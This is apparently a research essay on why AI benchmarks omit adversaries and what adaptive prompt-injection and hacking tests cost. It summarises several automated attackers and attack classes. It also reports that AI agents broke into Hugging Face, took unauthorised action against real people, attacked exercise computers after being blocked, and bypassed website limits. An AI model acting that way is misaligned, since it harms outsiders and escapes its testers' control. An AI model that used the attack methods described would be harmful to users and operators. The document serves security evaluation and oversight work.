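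The agents were OpenAI's, and the company was testing them in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). It has since said that Astra, which later solved Zero Energy, was not among them.

Experiments on ranges had already given some warning that a model might not stay inside the simulation as testers expected. When defenders blocked the model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, it sometimes attacked the computers that ran the exercise, and the researchers had to tell it that these were off limits. In one session it read the defender's instructions, which contained the passwords for the whole network.

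The break-in shows that AI agents can get into a defended live system, at least for a while, which no score on an undefended range could show. It also shows the value of responding, since Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion and its staff removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines. The company then improved its alarms so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response had been slower that weekend.

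A single incident can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many comparable systems would have kept the agents out. Hugging Face was also unusually exposed, since its business requires it to process files from strangers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on another target, a university network of about 8,000 machines, where a team of AI agents called ARTEMIS did better than nine of ten human testers.

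Defenders can use AI too, though not always as easily as attackers. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained many real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a similar concern from Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, who argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

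Martin also notes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so many of these systems were probably closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy. By late September, software makers were issuing a record number of security fixes, but nobody had observed a matching rise in cyberattacks. Defenders may have been stopping more attacks than the test scores suggest, or criminals may not have been using the best models yet.

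## What publishing, leaderboards and product launches reward

In each of the six cases, the best-known tests left out anyone who studies a particular system and works against it. Many people who built or used these tests knew this. Part of the reason for the omission is what researchers gain from publishing a score and what companies gain from advertising one.

### The benchmarks in product announcements

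In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted the benchmarks highlighted in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 different benchmarks and sorted them into 22 categories, such as mathematics, coding, translation and writing style, according to what each benchmark's creators said it measured.

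None of the 22 categories is security or resistance to attack. The nearest is "rule adherence", whose three benchmarks check whether a model keeps to a set of rules while it uses tools. Baack and colleagues say that no benchmark in their collection tested robustness against prompt injection. The first 100 benchmarks alphabetically in their open dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25* (AGIEval to INCLUDE), range from chart reading to operating an Android phone, but none tests security. One of them, HellaSwag, contains wrong answers that its creators selected because they fooled earlier models, but every new model gets the same fixed questions.

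Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public. Adversarial results often appear in model cards, including Anthropic's. The count therefore shows that developers rarely advertise such results, but it doesn't measure how often they produce them.

At least one of the announcements was also an exception, though it hardly changes the overall pattern. The safety section of Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Willison, included a chart of prompt injection success rates for Anthropic's models and their rivals. Baack and colleagues may have missed it because they counted a benchmark only if the announcement named it and gave its score in a main table or figure.

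The omission is odd because developers were increasingly advertising agents, which read text from strangers. The tests they used to advertise them included no hostile strangers. Over the year, announcements gave more space to strategic planning and tool use, and less to mathematics and coding. All 12 of the highlighted benchmarks for strategic planning came out in 2025, and 12 of the 13 for tool use in 2024 or 2025.

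The count can't tell us why. Nobody asked the developers how they had chosen, so any motive has to come from other evidence.

### Scores that other researchers can compare

Researchers need scores they can compare with other people's. Orr and Kang liken a shared dataset to a basketball court, where standard lines allow a win in Toronto to count for as much as a win in New Orleans. A team with a new method can run it on a standard test set, copy its rivals' scores from their papers and show that its own is higher.

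Adaptive attacks make scores much harder to compare, because each score depends on the attacker as well as the system. In the paper that introduced it, the k-Winners-Take-All image defence looked stronger than Mądry and colleagues' model, but better attacks later broke it. A fair comparison requires attacking both defences equally well, so copying a score from an earlier paper isn't enough.

Some direct evidence suggests that reviewers reward comparable scores. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best current systems, and one called this "a tradition". Reviewers had also asked one researcher to explain why a paper did not use larger models, which the researcher could not afford to run.

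None of the eight described a reviewer who objected to an adversarial test, so the claim that this pressure discourages such tests is an inference. The pressure also can't be the whole explanation, because the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined all came from a leading machine learning conference, whose reviewers had accepted papers about attacks.

### Established datasets and new ones

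A dataset is hard to replace once researchers have settled on it. According to Orr and Kang, a team may first choose one only because it is available. If the team's method succeeds, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that their own methods are better. The resulting citations make the dataset look as if the field had vetted it. Someone who builds a better dataset usually still has to report results on the old one, and the new one often remains a supplement.

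Researchers also use datasets for purposes far from the original ones. Orr and Kang cite an earlier study which found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. A recent example is GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions and the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' ranking. Its creators wanted to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. Developers now use it to show their models' scientific knowledge.

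Whoever reuses a dataset also inherits its assumptions. ImageNet has no attacker, and thousands of later teams tested on its photographs without having to decide whether to include one. Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers contain results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Bunzel took 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the leaderboard for the same photographs under attack. The gap is large, although the first number counts papers, the second counts models, and RobustBench accepts only some kinds of defence.

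Developers do not seem to avoid tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues note that more than 60% of the announcements that mentioned this test came out after that report. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test had only appeared in January and its use would probably have grown anyway.

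Habit explains much less about which benchmarks developers report at product launches. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the announcements had been published in the same year as the announcement, so developers will adopt a new test quickly when they want to. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 39% were reported for only one model. Developers willing to try so many unfamiliar tests could have tried one that includes an attacker.

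### Separate research communities

Another possible reason is that the people who care most about attacks don't run the leaderboards. Two of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed worked on computer systems and privacy. They felt no pressure to beat the top score, because their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees such as proofs. When asked what leaderboards lacked, only this group mentioned adversarial robustness. But neither researcher had known much about language model leaderboards before the interview.

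Seven of the eight people asked for information about cost, which was the most common request. If that is typical, leaderboard operators get far more requests for prices than for attack results. But eight people recruited largely through one Canadian university are not enough to show what is typical, and any conclusion about security researchers is based on only two of them.

The division between the fields is also incomplete. Researchers publish attacks and defences at both security and machine learning conferences, and some, such as Nicholas Carlini, have co-written many of the area's best-known papers. The ranking remains separate, however. Neither Sadeghi and colleagues nor Baack and colleagues show that separate conferences caused this, though it is a plausible contributing factor.

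### Who writes the tests

Companies now write many of the benchmarks on which they compete. Baack and colleagues looked up where the authors of the highlighted benchmarks worked:

| Benchmark authors | In industry | In academia |
|---|---|---|
| All highlighted benchmarks | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Benchmarks published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Benchmarks published in 2025, Western authors only | 64.5% | 27.9% |

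In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had created or helped create. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. Just over half of the 36 came out in 2025.

Baack and colleagues conclude that industry's share is growing, but their data cover only one year of announcements. A company can advertise its own benchmark on the day it is finished, whereas a university's may take a year or two to become widely used. The newest benchmarks in any year's announcements might therefore come disproportionately from industry, even if its share of all benchmarks never changed. The figures are good evidence that companies write many of the tests they advertise, but weaker evidence that industry's share is growing.

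Companies also decide how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding ability, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of agents, and xAI, the maker of Grok, once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

A company that writes its own benchmarks could include an attacker, and Anthropic has done so. However, a higher score on a science exam is good news to announce, and Hardt notes that shareholders now hear chief executives recite scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. An attack success rate is bad news even when it is low, because customers can see from it that the product can be broken. This probably discourages developers from advertising attack results, but that too is an inference from their behaviour.

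### Choosing which scores to publish

There is firmer evidence that some developers choose which of their capability scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used for Go. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models.

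"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site had not announced this policy, and most developers did not benefit from it.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose each measured rating misses the true one by a random amount, typically 10 points. Some ratings will be too high by chance, and the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, which can matter when the leading models are close together. Versions of a real model do differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. Singh and colleagues confirmed the effect by running simulations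 and submitting their own models.

Companies can also train for this leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from the site. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Work on resistance to attack would probably not have raised that score.

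Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study began after Cohere's model appeared less often than its rivals. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, although they also acknowledge the effort the leaderboard's organisers put into it.

Their evidence concerns ordinary capability scores. It shows that companies will select results when a leaderboard lets them, but not that any company has hidden a bad attack result. Developers do differ in how much they disclose. According to VentureBeat, in early 2026 Anthropic had published how the attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 grew as attempts increased from one to 200, with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published neither comparison for GPT-5.2, and for Gemini 3 Google had reported only improvements relative to its earlier models, from which customers can't work out how often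 attacks succeed.

### Tests that stay inside companies

Developers may also do much of their adversarial testing privately. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom then worked in industry. Those in industry said that companies rely on red-teaming, usage records and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks, to assess the systems they deploy. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave. Li and colleagues add that companies rarely share these internal tests or let outsiders examine them.

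One participant described the internal tests as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". Of the five people with published benchmarks, only one updated theirs regularly. The others had no plans to, because it would take time and money and they saw little reward. One of them didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmark. This suggests that adaptive tests are more common inside companies than among published benchmarks.

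The interviews are indirect evidence about attacks, because the participants' benchmarks dealt with subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. There were also only five participants, recruited mainly through professional contacts, so they can't represent the industry. Their accounts still fit the results in the previous sections, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported attacks they ran themselves.

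Companies have some good reasons to keep these tests private. One participant argued that a test question is valid only until its author shares it, because developers will then train on it. A published attack can also help criminals. But if a company keeps both the attacks and the results private, customers can't compare its product with a competitor's. The same participant also suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations, so they can say the product is fine.

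### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Leaving adversaries out of benchmarks could be a sensible choice, although everything so far makes it look like a failure of incentives. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He agrees with most of the usual complaints about them, including that they encourage gaming and serve the interests of large companies, but points out that they have driven decades of progress.

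His explanation is that benchmarks rank models well, even though the scores are unreliable. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 also tend to do well on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

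Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes the related argument that the critics and defenders of benchmarks are both right because they want different things from the score. Its best evidence is that every model lost accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs described earlier, but their ranking hardly changed.

If benchmarks exist to rank models, they may not need an attacker. Researchers can compare designs on a benign test, and security specialists can test the winner separately. Car buyers similarly use separate figures for fuel consumption and crash safety, and few would want them combined.

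### Whether rankings hold under attack

This defence would be strongest if the best model on a benign test were also the best under attack, because the ranking would then be useful to everybody. Most of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that it isn't.

In image recognition, the ranking of models changes completely when someone deliberately alters the images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model beats the most robust one on unaltered images but has no protection against such changes. Hardt's rankings hold well on this same dataset, but while the datasets in his examples differ in many ways, nobody built them to defeat a particular model.

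Language models show a milder version of the same problem. On Adversarial NLI, whether XLNet or RoBERTa scored higher depended on which model people had tried to fool. In the ToolHazard test of agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 was often the best at users' tasks, yet most of the attacks usually succeeded against it.

A likely reason is that natural changes affect all models in similar ways. A blurred or unusual photograph is harder for every classifier, so they all lose accuracy and keep roughly the same ranking. An attacker looks for one model's mistakes, which can be very different from those of another model with the same average accuracy.

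Capability and resistance to attack sometimes improve together. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, and GPT-5 resisted most of the ToolHazard attacks better than GPT-4.1. But The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded slightly less often against Opus 5 (2.0%) than against Mythos 5 (2.6%) or Fable 5 (2.8%), which belong to Anthropic's most powerful line of models. These differences are too small to show that stronger models are worse at defence, but they suggest that a buyer can't infer how models rank on security from how they rank on capability.

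Security rankings depend on which attack is used. In ToolHazard, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted four of the six attacks better than GPT-4.1 did, but the "reasoning criteria" wording succeeded about twice as often against Gemini as against GPT-4.1. A leaderboard based on that attack alone would have reversed the order given by most of the others. Hardt's argument that rankings are more reliable than scores may therefore not apply to attack tests.

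Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Their developers train them on so much of the internet that nobody can tell how well each one has been prepared for a given test. He compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder, and suggests giving every model the same preparation before testing it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few poor models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

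His defence is convincing for choosing between research methods, and it is a good reason to keep benign tests. He does not claim that these tests show which system is safest to deploy. But separating benign tests from security tests helps customers only if somebody runs the security tests on the same models and settings and publishes the results where customers will see them. In 2025 the announcements contained almost no security test results.

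### Pressure in the other direction

Some developers have begun to compete on security. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, it said the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model. According to Willison's description of the accompanying chart, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 92.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 87.8% against GPT-5.1 and 63% against Opus 4.5. A 63% success rate for attackers would look terrible by itself, but Anthropic could use it as a selling point because its rivals' rates were higher.

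This weakens the argument that attack results are always bad publicity. A company that does better than its competitors has a reason to publish its results, and its competitors then have to explain why they haven't published theirs. That pressure is weaker on a company that expects to come last.

Advertised security results can have the same faults as advertised capability scores. On a page about its defences against prompt injection, Anthropic presents results for Claude for Chrome, which lets a model operate a web browser. New safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic built the attacker, and all four models in the chart are its own. The attacker combines many techniques known to work, which makes the test more serious than replaying an old list of attacks, but outsiders can't use it to compare Claude with other products.

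It can also be unclear which system a figure describes. According to The Decoder, the widely reported zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser applies only when "Auto Mode" is on. This feature scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. A company that builds its own agent on the model without these two defences should not expect the same protection.

Independent leaderboards avoid some of these problems because the developer doesn't choose the test. RobustBench has run one for image classifiers since 2020, and Gray Swan runs one for agents. In July 2026 FAR.AI, which also worked on the Go attacks, published a leaderboard of how well models' safeguards resist people who want help with dangerous activities. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of defeating these safeguards varied more than a hundredfold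 between leading models, although it left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Differences that large are useful to a customer even if the exact figures are uncertain. But if developers compete on such a leaderboard, they will have a reason to train against its particular attacks, and its operators will have to keep finding new ones.

The law can require tests that the market doesn't reward. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. Article 15 requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as some hiring tools, to be able to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy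 and robustness.

The duty in Article 55 is narrow. Its purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, and an AI shop assistant that gives away its stock is very unlikely to qualify. Developers must also keep a description of their adversarial testing, which regulators can ask to see. But the Act does not require them to put the results in a product announcement, so a company could comply fully and still advertise only capability scores.

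## What an adversarial test costs to build and maintain

A developer willing to publish unfavorable results still has to pay for the test. An adversarial test needs everything an ordinary one does, plus a capable attacker, a setting where the attacker can act, and usually far more runs.

### Building a realistic network

Ghanem, who worked on AISI's cyber ranges, described the building costs in a February 2025 talk. Capture-the-flag tasks are cheap to host and score, since they typically run in a few containers (isolated environments that share one machine) on a simple network. Public tasks also come with free information about their difficulty, because hundreds of people may have tried them. But those people also post their solutions online, so AISI commissioned its own tasks and then had to get people to try them to learn how hard they were.

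A realistic company network needs both Windows and Linux machines, firewalls between its sections, and monitoring tools that an intruder might set off. If the attacker's goal is to disrupt industrial equipment, somebody has to simulate it. AISI decided that containers could not do all this and ran full virtual machines on powerful dedicated servers instead.

Software can generate networks, but these tend to lack a coherent story. In a real company, a document on one machine may reveal how another part of the network is laid out, and a designer has to plan such clues across the whole test network. Real intruders also spend a lot of time exploring and following false leads. Competition organisers leave this out because players find it boring, although Ghanem thought it was one of the most useful things to measure.

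Ghanem had looked for ready-made ranges, but most were for training people and often allowed only a narrow choice of actions, while others suited earlier kinds of AI. He suspected that few people build better ones because those with the right skills "are busy defending the actual systems", which he thought was probably a good thing. A larger budget could hire some of them away, but the systems they had been defending would then be less safe.

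AI may ease the shortage of defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one AI agent protected all 30 machines on a network for a little over a dollar, but someone had to build that network first.

### Counting the runs

Running AgentDojo's 97 user tasks once on each of ten models takes 970 runs. If an attacker gets 100 adaptive attempts at each task, the same comparison takes up to 97,000 runs. The attacker can stop at the first success, so the most resistant models need the most runs.

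An adversarial test is also more expensive to maintain. An eleventh model adds 97 runs to the ordinary test but up to 9,700 to the adversarial one. If all the developers change their defences, the tester has to start again, because attacks adapted to the old defences may reveal little about the new ones.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent several times on each task and reporting its average and worst performance, and how much its results vary. Repeating the adversarial comparison five times would bring the total to as many as 485,000 runs.

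When Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5, their most thorough attack allowed 529 attempts at each of 97 scenarios, or up to about 51,000 runs for one attacker and one model. They left out the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four attackers with hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

The price of a run varies enormously. The same attack made 305,400 runs in 96 GPU-hours on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that the researchers ran on their own hardware (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models). If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, that is less than $300 in total. A single run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168. At that price, running the model 12 times against each of five different defenders would cost about $10,000, not counting the work of building the defenders.

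Human attackers can be cheap. The $171,800 in prizes for the 2025 agent competition comes to about $86 per participant, 10 cents per attempt and less than $3 per successful attack. But these averages exclude the cost of running 22 models and paying experts to hear appeals. They are also low because almost 2,000 people took part for the chance of a prize, and hiring them by the hour would have cost far more.

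### What a failed attack proves

No number of failed attacks proves that a system is safe. Damianakis and Psounis explain one reason by sorting attacks into classes according to how the attacker words the injected text. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacker who uses only class c. The system is at most as secure as its weakest class. If a tester tries only some of the classes, then

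lowest R_c among the classes tested ≥ lowest R_c among all classes

Suppose an agent withstands 99% of false claims of authority, 95% of fictional stories and 40% of forged system messages. A tester who leaves out forged messages will report a worst case of 95%, and more attempts with the other two classes of attack will not reveal the mistake. Damianakis and Psounis use a list of six classes and cite a finding that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them.

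Testers can instead ask how much an attack would cost. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this for checking whether an agent can break into the benchmark itself and steal the answers. If an agent told to cheat has not succeeded after spending, say, $10,000, the testers treat the benchmark as secure enough. The researchers acknowledge that this is "not a guarantee", but it gives testers a claim that others can check.

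A claim that a system survived an attack of a given cost goes out of date as attacks get cheaper. On Zero Energy, for example, five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost as much as two runs of GPT-6 Astra. A system that survived a $10,000 attack last year may not survive one today, even if nobody has changed it.

### One model, several scores

An attack success rate also depends on the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis compared their own program, AutoPI, with other automated attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI uses a language model to write injections. It can either try every technique on a list and then rewrite the failures, or keep rewriting AgentDojo's ready-made attack. PIMiner builds a library of strategies through practice runs beforehand. Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model against increasingly resistant targets.

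All the results below are for Qwen3.6-35B. The four adaptive attacks had roughly equal computing budgets, including any training.

| Attack | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's ready-made attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the ready-made attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
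| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

(The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs.)

A developer could report a success rate of 43% or 84% for the same model, depending on which adaptive attacker it chose. Giving every attacker the same number of attempts would not make the comparison fair, because attempts differ in cost. PIMiner writes about 10,000 tokens per attempt, and with training included, each attempt costs about 24 times as much as one of AutoPI's.

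Two results reported on AgentDojo may not be comparable, because one paper may have left out part of the benchmark. A fourth attacker, AutoDojo, skips AgentDojo's office tasks, which are the hardest and make up 560 of the 949 scenarios. Climbing the Hill succeeds in 96.9% of the remaining scenarios, compared with 84.1% of the full set. Skipping the office tasks can therefore change a reported success rate by about 13 percentage points.

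### Old attacks and secret ones

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that security benchmarks become outdated faster than most others, because people constantly find and fix weaknesses in software. They cite early intrusion detection datasets, which were obsolete within two years. Newer hacking benchmarks such as CyberGym, which is built from 1,507 known software flaws, will become outdated too.

An old benchmark can overstate or understate risk, depending on what it measures. The flaws in an old hacking test may be described in a model's training data, so the model's score can overstate its ability to find new ones. An old collection of prompt injections makes current models look more secure than they are.

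Testers could replace some of the tasks regularly. They could also test agents on live systems, but these change daily, so a score from March would not be comparable with one from June. Abdelnabi and colleagues favour combining a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time with a changing set for current threats. This is sensible, but the tester then has to maintain two benchmarks. Attacks may also become harder to find, which is why the Dynabench team expected its costs to rise.

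Damianakis and Psounis released their code and the attacks it produced so that others could check their results, but criminals can also download both, and developers can train models on the attacks. Keeping an attack program private avoids these problems but makes it harder to compare models. Damianakis and Psounis could not include OpenAI's GPT-Red, for instance, because they knew of no public code for it. Nobody can compare how OpenAI's models and a competitor's perform against GPT-Red unless OpenAI runs the test or shares the program.

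### Keeping the test contained

In tests of hacking ability, the AI system may attack something outside the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is carefully checked encryption software and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, a capable agent may find it easier to break out and look up the answer than to break the encryption.

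The damage can also reach outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times on seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a member of the public recognised and rejected what one agent was trying to do.

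AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Its general security monitoring detected the activity, but it had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. Staff shut down the runs within an hour of the alert and then spent days reviewing all 122. AISI is now building finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action immediately, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

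Anthropic faced similar burdens after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave its models internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Before a test, the organisation should check that the environment is sealed and have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

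Checking past tests also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. A later review scanned 481 million transcripts, according to the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was only supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Ordinary tests therefore need containment too, since nobody was attacking the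 model or asking it to attack anyone.

A live website contains whatever strangers have written on it, but a tester who works with a copy has to guess what a hostile stranger would write. Tests like AgentDojo already work this way and need much less protection.

Adding a defender could make a hacking test harder to contain. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, and a good defender can make a task nearly impossible. That may be why blocked models in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* attacked the exercise's own computers.

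### What automated attackers save

Automated attackers have made some of this work much cheaper. AutoPI needs no training and no access to a model's internal parameters. Damianakis and Psounis wrote only a little connecting code to move it from AgentDojo to another benchmark, IPI Arena. It succeeded in 14 of IPI Arena's 41 scenarios, close to PIMiner's 16 and Climbing the Hill's 15. A small research group can now run hundreds of thousands of adaptive attacks on an open model without paying anyone to write them.

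The savings are smaller for leading commercial models, because the tester must still pay for every run of the model under attack. Training can also be expensive. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill on their own hardware would take about 78 GPU-hours. Its inventors trained the released version against paid commercial models, which may have cost considerably more.

Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. In Climbing the Hill, more than 99% of the successful injections claimed some kind of authority. OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow group of strategies when it trained against a single defender. A program rewarded only for success gains little from finding a second method once the first one works, so it can reach a high success rate without finding most of a model's weaknesses.

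This matters to developers who use the attacks for training. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that trained a model on automated attacks, most of which followed two patterns. This training made the model slightly less secure against a different family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

AutoPI produces more varied injections because it works through a list of techniques, which somebody had to write. It also uses one technique per injection, while a typical hand-picked injection combines three. The benchmark sets the attacker's goal and where the text will appear. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter who forged board documents to get free stock from an AI shopkeeper made all of those choices alone.

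Abdelnabi and colleagues add that an AI system that writes tests may share blind spots with the one that takes them. They recommend using several models to reduce this risk. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks on every target, including Qwen3.6-35B itself.

In a contest that Nasr and colleagues held in 2025, the participants together outdid the automated attacker. This is still the clearest evidence that people find attacks that programs miss, but the contest didn't compare the two at equal cost, and automated attackers have improved since. Damianakis and Psounis compared only automated attackers, so their results don't show whether the newer programs have caught up with people.

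The Go attacks suggest that human and automated attackers are useful for different jobs. It took a program to play enough games to discover the ring weakness, but people were much better at using the idea against other Go programs.
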